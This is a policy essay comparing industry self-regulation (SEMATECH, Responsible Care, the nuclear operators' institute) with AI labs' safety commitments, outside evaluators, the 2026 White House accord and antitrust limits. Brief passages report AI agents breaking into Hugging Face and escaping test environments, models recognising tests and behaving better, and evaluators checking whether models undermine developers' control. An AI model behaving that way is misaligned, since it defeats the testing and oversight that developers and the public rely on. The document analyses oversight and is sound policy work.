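Meanwhile, the American companies that built chipmaking machines were losing ground. In 1980 the nine largest equipment makers in the world were all American, and by 1990 four of the top five were Japanese. Every member of SEMATECH needed good machines and could help suppliers improve them without revealing its own manufacturing recipes. In its second year, the consortium began to move its money from joint work among chipmakers to projects with their suppliers.

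The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989), an outside body, had already listed a stronger supplier base among the consortium's expected benefits. The review made this side benefit the main purpose. The review was also serious. When Bill George of Motorola became SEMATECH's chief operating officer in 1991, he carried a notebook with a page headed "Reasons we should have a fab" (a chip factory). He found enough reasons to keep the factory open, but not to use it for volume production.

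*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) and *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) describe how much the terms changed along with the aim.

| Term | Early years | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Production lines in SEMATECH's own factory | Contracts with equipment makers |
| Spending on equipment makers | Under $30 million in 1989 | About $130 million of $233 million in 1991 |
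| Members' head start on new equipment | One year | Six to nine months, from late 1991 |
| New knowledge | Licensed only to members for two years | No exclusive period |
| Foreign chipmakers | Turned away | Admitted to one project from 1995, and to the restructured consortium in 1999 |
| Federal money | About half the budget | None after fiscal 1996 |

The suppliers also worried that competitors might see their newest machines if they brought them to a shared factory. SEMATECH therefore moved most equipment projects to the suppliers' own sites and generally let them keep the intellectual property. In the terms of the two process models, the members had found a more efficient aim and then had to make it fair to their new partners, the suppliers.

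Some members disagreed with the change. LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced their withdrawal in January 1992 and Harris followed a year later, all complaining that SEMATECH had strayed from developing advanced processes towards giving money to equipment companies. Members could leave after giving two years' notice. In 1994, according to press reports, AT&T gave notice that it might leave, which kept its options open and let the other members know it was unhappy.

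Outsiders objected too. Robert Graham, who ran an equipment company without a SEMATECH contract, called the consortium "kingmakers" because it picked one company for each technology, usually the biggest. T. J. Rodgers of Cypress Semiconductor complained of "kick-back contracts", since some of the money for suppliers paid for joint work with SEMATECH's own members. SEMATECH put that share at 4–5% of $160 million in contracts, or $6–8 million. Smaller firms also had a grievance about the dues. Members paid 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, so a firm with sales of $40 million would have paid 2.5% and one with sales of $5 billion only 0.3%. Few small chipmakers therefore took part when the members reconsidered their aims.

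### How cooperation took hold

In *Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry* (1995), Larry Browning, Janice Beyer and Judy Shetler studied SEMATECH from the inside, using observation, interviews and archives. They argue that a "moral community" grew out of the disorder and ambiguity of the early years, in which people and firms contributed to the industry without asking for an immediate return. New practices and structures then made this behaviour routine. In their account, the early confusion was partly useful because nobody had yet fixed how things should be done.

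According to the study, members could change SEMATECH's aim partly because some of them were already giving more than the rules required, so the others had less reason to see every proposal as an attempt to gain an advantage. However, the researchers drew this explanation from the SEMATECH case itself and didn't test it on a consortium that failed. The departures of 1992 and 1993 also show that the moral community had limits.

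### What SEMATECH did to research spending

Irwin and Klenow asked whether membership made firms spend more or less on research. Under their "commitment" hypothesis, members promise one another to fund research that also benefits rivals, so total spending should rise. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members stop paying separately for the same work, so total spending should fall. They compared members with non-members in a sample of 71 firms, controlling for lasting differences between firms, the year and each firm's age.

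Membership seemed to lower research spending as a share of sales by 1 to 1.8 percentage points. The members in the sample sold $20.7 billion in 1991, so a drop of 1.4 points, the middle of that range, would save them about $300 million a year. That fits the sharing hypothesis. Lower spending is not a loss of research if each firm gets the same knowledge for less money. Membership showed no clear effect on productivity.

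Flamm and Wang re-examined the study and found serious errors. The published results for research as a share of sales and as a share of assets were swapped. One estimate, printed as a fall of 1.04 percentage points, should have been a fall of about 0.01. Twelve of the 71 firms did not make or design chips. After correcting these problems and adding more firms and years, Flamm and Wang still found signs that SEMATECH reduced its members' spending somewhat, but the estimates were unstable and very imprecise. They also showed that a fall in spending isn't enough to tell which hypothesis is right. The often-repeated $300 million figure is therefore best treated as a rough guess.

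Even a precise estimate would not show whether the change of aim worked, because the original data combine 1988 to 1993 into a single period that includes both the years of the production lines and the years of the supplier contracts. American chipmakers and equipment makers regained market share around this time, but the dollar had also fallen, a trade agreement had restrained Japanese competition, and demand had moved towards microprocessors, where American firms were strong.

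The members' response to the end of federal funding is better evidence that they valued the result. The original plan was for five years of public money, but Congress extended it because of the slow start, and the government eventually paid about $850 million. In 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would stop relying on the subsidy, which ended in fiscal 1996 by mutual agreement. The members then paid more than before. Firms that could leave and had lost half their outside funding would probably not have paid more for a body they thought useless. This does not show whether the public got good value. The founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI are also going ahead without public backing, though not by choice.

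SEMATECH also tried out a new aim cautiously. When the industry had to move to larger wafers, SEMATECH set up a separate project in 1995 that foreign chipmakers could join. Early plans had mentioned as much as $100 million a year. The 13 firms that joined chose an 18-month trial costing $26 million, or about $2 million each, and later extended it. A lab coalition could test a contentious subject the same way, with only the willing members paying, before asking the whole group to change its charter.

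### Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice, improve public understanding of AI and give companies and outside groups a place to talk. Non-profit organisations and researchers also joined, and the founders gave them as many board seats as the companies had. The partnership had a far wider range of members than SEMATECH, but its aims were far less specific because no member had a problem as concrete as a faulty production line.

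Baidu, the first Chinese company to join the Partnership on AI, left in 2020. It reportedly gave the cost of membership as its reason, although relations between China and the United States were also getting worse. The Partnership lost its main link to China's AI industry at a time when such links were becoming rare.

Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 and publicly explained why. It had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society regularly, and it saw a shrinking role for groups like itself. It had also come to support a ban on facial recognition and similar technology that makes mass surveillance possible. The Partnership was unlikely to endorse such a ban because its members included companies that sold the technology.

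Access Now saw the Partnership's purpose as changing what companies did, while many of the companies were satisfied with discussion and shared guidance. The founding text fitted both readings, so the Partnership could succeed by one and fail by the other. A joint review might have led the members to adopt a firmer aim, such as requiring companies to answer the group's recommendations in writing. Access Now might equally have learned sooner that the companies would never agree to one.

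The Partnership has since grown to more than 100 member organisations and concentrates on guidance. In 2023 it published guidance on releasing large general models safely and a framework for AI-made images, audio and video. Supporters of the framework agreed to submit case studies of how they applied it, which can inform later editions. In 2025 the Partnership turned to how to detect failures in AI agents as they happen. But when the largest companies wanted to exchange sensitive information in 2023, they started the Frontier Model Forum instead of remaking the Partnership. Starting a new body is often easier than persuading 100 members to change an old one, but the new Forum left out the non-profits.

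### When one company changes the terms alone

A reappraisal is one-sided when a single company changes a commitment that others have come to rely on. The clearest AI example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It is not a coalition agreement, but other labs adopted similar policies after Anthropic published it in September 2023, and each could see what the others had promised. The first version committed Anthropic to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures did not keep up with the models' abilities.

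Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would now delay development if it had a significant lead over its competitors and judged the risk of catastrophe to be serious. Without such a lead, it no longer promises to stop. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds a published roadmap of safety goals, regular reports on the risks of its models, and outside review of those reports in some cases.

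Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be among the leaders in safety research. The company also argued that the science of measuring dangerous abilities left too much room for dispute, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no single company could meet some of the strictest requirements, such as protecting a model against the most capable governments. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

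These are versions of the argument about the lone cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma, and they have some merit. But critics pointed out that Anthropic knew it had rivals when it made its pledge in 2023, and that people had trusted the company, or gone to work for it, partly because of that pledge. An earlier version of its policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, so the company had foreseen the problem and had a narrower answer to it. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, accepted that Anthropic had reasons for the change. But he worried that because the new policy no longer has a fixed line that forces a stop, it could lead to a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

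The condition is also a weak basis for cooperation. Suppose three labs are within weeks of one another and all adopt it. None has a significant lead, so none has promised to pause, however dangerous the next model looks. Each lab also judges for itself whether it is ahead. A promise by each lab to pause if the other two do would cover this case. Anthropic could not create such an arrangement alone, but it reasons that some measures only work if everyone takes them, which is an argument for negotiating one.

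Anthropic followed a procedure. Its rules required board approval for changes, and it published the new text and its reasons, which is more openness than a lapsed pledge usually gets. But no one outside the company had to agree. In SEMATECH, a member that wanted lighter duties had to persuade thirteen others who would take on the extra burden. A company that reviews its own promise doesn't have to persuade anyone else, and it is under the most pressure to relax the promise when keeping it starts to require sacrifices.

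### Rules that make a review useful

A *scheduled review* lets members raise a problem without accusing anyone of failure. It works better when the schedule includes targets. *A Report to Congress*, by the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH, describes SEMATECH's plan for circuits 0.8 microns wide in 1989, 0.5 in 1991 and 0.35 in 1993. AI moves faster than chip manufacturing did, so a coalition of AI labs would need a review at least once a year and an extra one after any serious incident.

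*Expiry dates* require a rule's supporters to win a vote to keep it, instead of requiring its opponents to win a vote to repeal it. Suppose a coalition of six members needs four votes for any decision and splits three to three over a testing rule. The rule ends if members had to renew it, but stays if they had to repeal it. Expiry suits experimental rules and members-only privileges, which tend to outlast their purpose. It is riskier for basic protections, because they can lapse while the danger remains, as the 2024 elections accord did.

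Exit rules affect how honest a review can be. If members can leave overnight, any of them can threaten to walk out mid-discussion. SEMATECH required two years' notice, which gave the other members time to plan and kept the departing member paying. In an agreement on restraint, two years would be too long to bind a lab that believed its rivals were cheating, but even 60 days' notice would prevent a surprise. A coalition should also ask departing members for their reasons, because Access Now's resignation letter was more informative than most annual reports.

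The rules for amending a coalition's aims determine how far the least willing member can hold everyone back. Suppose six labs would accept a delay of at most 8, 6, 5, 4, 2 and 0 weeks for extra safety tests. If the decision must be unanimous, they can't agree to any delay. If four votes are enough, they can agree to four weeks, but the last two labs may leave. The coalition can instead set a two-week minimum for the five willing labs and let some of them promise more. Agreeing on the least demanding terms is sometimes a worthwhile start, provided that members record what the more willing labs would have accepted and return to it at the next review.

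A review can also move a coalition towards whatever its members find easy. SEMATECH's new aim was easier because it didn't require rivals to share their secrets. Craig Fields, a former head of the defence agency that helped to fund SEMATECH, noted that it had not met its original, much larger goal of regaining leadership. The change was still defensible because poor equipment was one cause of poor manufacturing. The Frontier Model Forum's move to address the copying of models is harder to judge, as it serves the members' revenue as well as safety. After changing an aim, members can guard against drift by continuing to report on the original problem. Outsiders will then at least be able to see if agents keep escaping from test environments while the coalition publishes more and more about something else.

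Members may also use a review to drop commitments that have become burdensome. A coalition can't forbid members from ever relaxing a rule, because some rules turn out to be useless, but it can make relaxing a rule harder than tightening it. For example, it can require public reasons, a waiting period, and five votes out of six instead of four. It can also apply the old rule to any model already in training, so that no lab can vote to remove a duty that is about to delay its next launch.

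## Checking that members keep their commitments

A member can ignore a promise without formally changing it, so rules about changing promises aren't enough. To deter this, a coalition has to check what its members do and penalize cheating. The American chemical and nuclear power industries each set up a safety scheme after a disaster, but the chemical companies checked one another much less strictly than the nuclear operators did. AI companies have been making joint safety promises since 2023, but until recently there were few checks on whether they kept them.

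### From a promise to a penalty

Checking a commitment takes five steps. The table shows them for a group of labs that promise to test new models for hacking ability before release.

| Step | In the example | If the step is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testable promise | Every lab runs the same 200 hacking tasks before a release | A lab runs five easy tasks and says it tested "appropriately" |
| Access | An outside checker reads the logs and repeats some tasks | The checker has only the lab's own summary |
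| Finding | The checker states whether the lab kept the promise | Evidence piles up and nobody draws a conclusion |
| Disclosure | The finding goes to the other labs, an insurer or the public | Nobody who could react knows about the breach |
| Consequence | The lab repeats the tests, pays a fine or loses benefits | Everyone knows about the breach and nothing happens |

Suppose that skipping the tests saves a lab $10 million, and that each of the four steps after the promise works 80% of the time, independently of the others. The lab then pays a penalty 41% of the time (0.8 to the fourth power), so the penalty must exceed about $24 million for cheating to lose money on average. If one of the steps never works, no penalty is large enough. Slow checking also weakens the threat of a penalty, because a lab that cheats keeps its gains until its rivals notice.

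Fines are also hard to enforce in a voluntary coalition because a member can leave instead of paying. A lab that values its membership at $15 million will leave rather than pay a $24 million fine. The coalition can solve this problem by collecting a deposit from every member in advance, or by finding an outside party, such as an insurer or a regulator, that will also respond to a breach.

### Responsible Care

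In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In the late 1980s the main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership. The programme's six codes listed 106 management practices for purposes such as preventing pollution, protecting workers and preparing for emergencies.

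The programme's codes told firms how to manage pollution but not how much to cut it. Members graded their own progress, and in the early years no outside auditor checked the grades. The association could expel a firm that fell short, but it had no record of doing so.

Researchers could measure the results anyway, because US law requires plants to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used these reports to follow about 3,600 plants, owned by 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. The firms that joined were already polluting more than comparable firms, and they then improved more slowly than non-members.

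King and Lenox scored plants relative to one another, so their result shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated the size in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, using a statistical method meant to separate the effect of joining from differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset more than three years of the average decline.

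King and Lenox blame opportunism. A firm could benefit from the programme's good name and leave the expense to others, since nobody would punish it. The pattern fits this explanation, but neither study could compare Responsible Care with a version that had penalties, so they don't prove that penalties would have fixed the problem.

*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), a second paper by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found, however, that the same programme reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69%. One likely reason is that an explosion wrecks a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Firms seem to have followed the programme's advice where it also protected them. Good advice might likewise be enough to get AI labs to keep agents from deleting the labs' own data, but a coalition would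 need penalties to enforce a promise that mainly protects outsiders.

The trade association later began to require certification by outside auditors.

### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania misread the effects of a stuck valve and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the lesson never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. By the end of 1979 the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

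INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes staff from other companies, spends roughly two weeks watching operators at work and reading records. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the grades from the public, but the chief executives of all the companies learn how each plant did at a closed annual meeting. An executive whose plant did badly has to face colleagues who know that an accident there could close their own plants.

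The grades also affect a company's costs. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an industry-owned insurer, requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers their grades when setting premiums. A company that left INPO would therefore have to find other insurance for a plant worth billions of dollars.

Joseph Rees, who studied INPO from the inside for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributes INPO's influence mainly to the companies' shared fate. The public would blame all of them for the next accident, so each had a stake in how the others ran their plants. Many managers had also served in the US Navy's nuclear programme and brought its strict standards with them. But he also gives an important role to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that can fine a company or shut its plant.

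For years, INPO criticised how the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania ran it, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing letter about its management, and its top executives left in early 1988. Peer pressure had not been enough until the regulator closed the plant, but the regulator's order alone might not have forced the executives out.

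American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, and serious incidents became much rarer. It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every company joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the companies spent heavily on equipment and training. Business changes contributed too. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) linked a 10% improvement in operating performance to the sale of many plants to companies in competitive electricity markets and the mergers that went with it.

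INPO can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it. INPO probably made American plants safer, since its inspections covered things the NRC's rules did not, but nobody has a sound estimate of how much.

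The two industries differ more in who could act on their disclosures than in how much they disclosed. Anyone could look up a chemical plant's emissions, but the trade association attached no penalty to them. INPO's grades are secret, but they are shared with the insurer and with other utilities' chief executives, whose opinions a chief executive finds hard to ignore. AI labs that don't want to publish their weaknesses could copy INPO's approach. The drawback is that outsiders can't tell when the checker has become too lenient.

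### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and by July 2024 sixteen companies had made them. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release, protect the weights from theft, and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. The government did not set up a system to check whether the companies kept these promises.

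In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned each commitment into specific criteria and scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed publicly. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They also did poorly on providing channels for outsiders to report flaws.

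A score of zero means that a company published nothing that met the criteria, but it may still protect its model weights very well. Companies have a decent reason to say little about how they guard their weights, since the details could help a thief. But an outside auditor could confirm that the protection exists without describing it. The scores also depend on how the researchers turned vague promises into criteria. The companies should have defined those criteria when they made the promises.

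The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were easier to check in one respect. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would state which risks it considered intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. Twenty companies eventually signed. In 2025 the non-profit evaluator METR counted 12 companies that had published such policies. Several of these policies appeared in the last days before the summit, so the deadline probably helped.

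The frameworks varied in quality. xAI met the deadline with a draft that applied only to future models. It promised a revised version within three months but took about six. There were also disputes about what the commitments required. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a report on its safety tests some weeks later. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google, which had treated the first release as experimental, replied that it was keeping them. The wording of the commitments didn't settle who was right, and no one was responsible for deciding. Signatories that published no framework faced no consequences.

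### Evaluators inside the labs

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do damage while only the lab's staff are using it. Much of the danger also depends on the lab's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't see by testing the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so long before any public release, so a test just before release could not have caught them. Apollo evaluates models for a living, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

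In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". ABC News reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic was the first to act, giving six people from METR access to its models on 15 October. They also received office space, company hardware and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is so far the only evaluator on the highest of three access levels. Evaluators on the middle level see less but may publish without the company's approval. Those on the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio,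 carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as participants and sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Apollo is examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is to look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce has six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

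The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, which are the best documented.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to speak as they would to colleagues | Approved staff only, unless OpenAI is told first |
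| Publishing | No prior approval | Two reports; anything learned from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| What the company can remove | Customer data, legally privileged material, some details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Explaining the gaps | METR can describe what is missing and say whether it agrees | Apollo can explain how removals and refusals limit its conclusions |

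Critics say OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the scopes were narrow and that no evaluator could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that staff help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers all four organisations good choices. But he notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its promises to the White House without mentioning Altman's stronger one, and that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

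The rule on conversations matters most for finding things the company doesn't know about or would prefer to hide. An engineer who has seen a monitoring system fail will hesitate to tell Apollo if OpenAI learns of the conversation first. Apollo's right to explain its limits is a partial remedy, because a reader who learns that OpenAI declined to confirm something can draw conclusions from that. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the deal.

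Independence is harder to judge than access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money. But Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own evaluators and set the terms of their access, and either can decline to invite an evaluator back. METR now works inside both companies, so it can compare them, but a mistake in its methods would affect the checks on two leading labs. The teams are also small. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, according to the LinkedIn count made for "Pacing the Frontier", so a team of six evaluators has to choose carefully where to look.

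The announcements describe access and future reports but give no findings. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, they will end in mid-March 2027. Neither pledge sets a penalty for a lab that refuses access or ignores a warning, so for now the consequences depend on what customers, legislators and courts do with the reports.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, spreads a weaker form of outside checking to more companies. President Trump signed it with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business some accounts list as xAI. It fits on one page and sets out four layers of control, which National Law Review describes as follows:

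1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical threats and for models that get into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board reviews both sets of reports and sees that the company acts on them.

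The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and good practice. (Whether the accord protects such meetings from antitrust claims is a separate question.)

These layers are sensible, and banks and listed companies have used the same ones for decades. But the accord lacks most of the detail that would make them testable. It doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor must examine, or whether anyone outside the company will see the result. It imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president described the approach as "self-policing".

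Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that an audit firm might help design a lab's controls and then assess its own work, or agree to leave the largest risks out of the audit and issue a favourable report on the rest. Two labs could then claim to have met the same commitment after audits of very different quality. Desai's company sells AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the gap she describes is plain from the text. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is meant to fill it by certifying auditors.

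Certification may not be enough if labs go on choosing and paying their auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, each plant hired its own pollution auditor, and the auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. AI companies have the same conflict of interest, and they could pay into a similar pool and let someone else assign the auditors. Repeat checks would be harder to arrange, however, because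 judging whether a lab's monitoring works is more complicated than measuring pollution.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the heads of the federal task force on AI. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) cites a report that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. CNA reports a second deadline, 31 January 2027, in addition to the year-end deadline for internal teams and auditors. By then each company is to have minimum internal standards for its controls and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

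The steps come in an odd order. A company can hire an auditor a month before it has any standards to audit against, and the board will review compliance before an outsider has had time to check much. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), no one has set a date for finishing an audit. The same article, which no other report confirms, says that the task force will deal with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, although Nvidia and SpaceX aren't members.

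By early December, OpenAI had tied its four evaluators to the accord, and Anthropic had named METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The reports of the December meeting name no auditor for Google, Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX. They also record no agreement on common standards, so each company may write its own.

The task force could become the outside party that reacts to a breach. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head it. The Commission can already take action against companies that deceive their customers, so a lab would run a legal risk if it announced an audit and never had one, but not if it had a poor audit and described it accurately. The Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, may also be reluctant to enforce the accord, because he is reportedly suspicious of the labs'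 safety campaign.

### Does a voluntary scheme need the state?

Sceptics can point out that Responsible Care had no regulator behind its codes and its members polluted more, and that INPO, which did have a regulator behind it, still struggled with Peach Bottom until the regulator stepped in. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found a similar pattern among American industrial plants that had promised to check their own compliance with air pollution law. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if government inspectors watched them closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had been directly threatened with punishment when they made it, perhaps because the threat drew in firms that only wanted to placate the inspectors.

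A voluntary scheme can also delay the law it needs, because legislators have less reason to act on a problem that an industry says it is already handling. Several economists have argued that heading off regulation is a main reason firms regulate themselves. Congress has not passed any of the bills before it that would require independent audits and incident reports from AI companies, and the accord could delay them.

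Defenders reply that a law has to tell companies what to do, so someone must first find out what works. In American nuclear power, a voluntary scheme supplied the method for training plant staff, but it took an act of Congress and a lawsuit to make it compulsory. In 1982 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to regulate this training. The NRC issued only a policy statement and relied instead on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that had begun to accredit the plants' training programmes. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had demanded binding rules. The NRC's 1993 rule followed the same general approach to training as INPO's programme, and plants could satisfy it through INPO's accreditation.

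Something similar has begun with AI. Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind in 2023, and the Seoul commitments spread the idea. Since January 2026, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The state can also fine a developer up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework. That is a small sum for a leading lab, and the risk of a fine gives cautious developers a reason to promise less, but the Seoul commitments had no penalty for a breach. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

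States can also act without a new scheme. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general claimed that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The court has yet to test that claim. But a lab that knows it may have to defend its conduct in court has a stronger reason to take an evaluator's warning seriously than the accord gives it.

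The sceptics have better evidence on whether voluntary schemes change behaviour by themselves, while the defenders have better evidence on where workable rules come from. Which effect matters more for AI depends on whether laws follow and what they copy. If a legislature adopted the accord as it stands, "independent" would remain undefined, and a lab could meet its legal duty with an auditor it had picked for being easy to please. Lawmakers could learn more from the trials at Anthropic and OpenAI, especially about what goes wrong, such as which records an evaluator needed and didn't get, and how long a lab took to act on a warning. METR and Apollo are free to publish such details, but SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission.

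## Competition law and agreements to slow down

New laws can make a coalition's promises binding, but existing competition law, called antitrust law in the US, may forbid some of those promises because it prohibits rivals from agreeing not to compete. One lab warning another about a jailbreak has little effect on competition, but an agreement to delay new models is close to what the law is meant to prevent, even if the labs' only motive is safety.

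### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, because read literally it would ban most business contracts. A supplier that promises its whole output to one customer, for example, can't sell to anyone else.

A plaintiff first has to prove an agreement between separate companies. The agreement doesn't have to be in writing, and courts can infer it from what the companies did. Two labs that independently decide to delay a launch haven't broken Section 1, even if each was watching the other. The plaintiff then has to show that the agreement was unreasonable, which courts decide in two main ways.

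The *per se rule* covers agreements that almost always hurt customers, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output. The court doesn't ask whether the agreement did harm or served a good purpose. Felstead gives an example of a violation that a lab might commit unintentionally. Rivals that agree not to undercut each other so that all can afford safety research are still fixing prices.

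The *rule of reason* covers most other agreements. Suppose two labs build a shared test of whether models can help make biological weapons, and someone sues them. The plaintiff has to show that the arrangement substantially harms competition. The labs can answer that it makes their products better, and the plaintiff can reply that the labs could have achieved the same improvement in a way that restricts competition less.

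The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private customers can all enforce antitrust law. A private plaintiff who wins gets three times the loss. If a court found that a joint slowdown had cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each for six months, the loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the labs. Even a 5% chance of that outcome is an expected loss of $18 million, before legal fees.

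### Five kinds of cooperation by legal risk

Felstead's 2025 paper argues that most safety cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge, and that uncertainty about the law deters labs more than the law itself does. The table ranks five kinds of cooperation from least to most legally risky. The order follows from his reasoning, although he doesn't rank them himself.

| Cooperation | Example | Likely test | What would make it riskier |
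|---|---|---|---|
| Joint research | Two labs develop a way to detect deceptive models | Rule of reason | A promise not to do separate research |
| Threat sharing | A lab warns its rivals about a jailbreak | Rule of reason | Including prices, customers or launch dates |
| Common standards | All labs run the same test before a release | Rule of reason | Shutting out rivals, or a joint refusal to deal with firms that fail |
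| Coordinated release | Labs agree that none will launch a new kind of agent before June | Uncertain, possibly per se | A date chosen without any evidence of danger |
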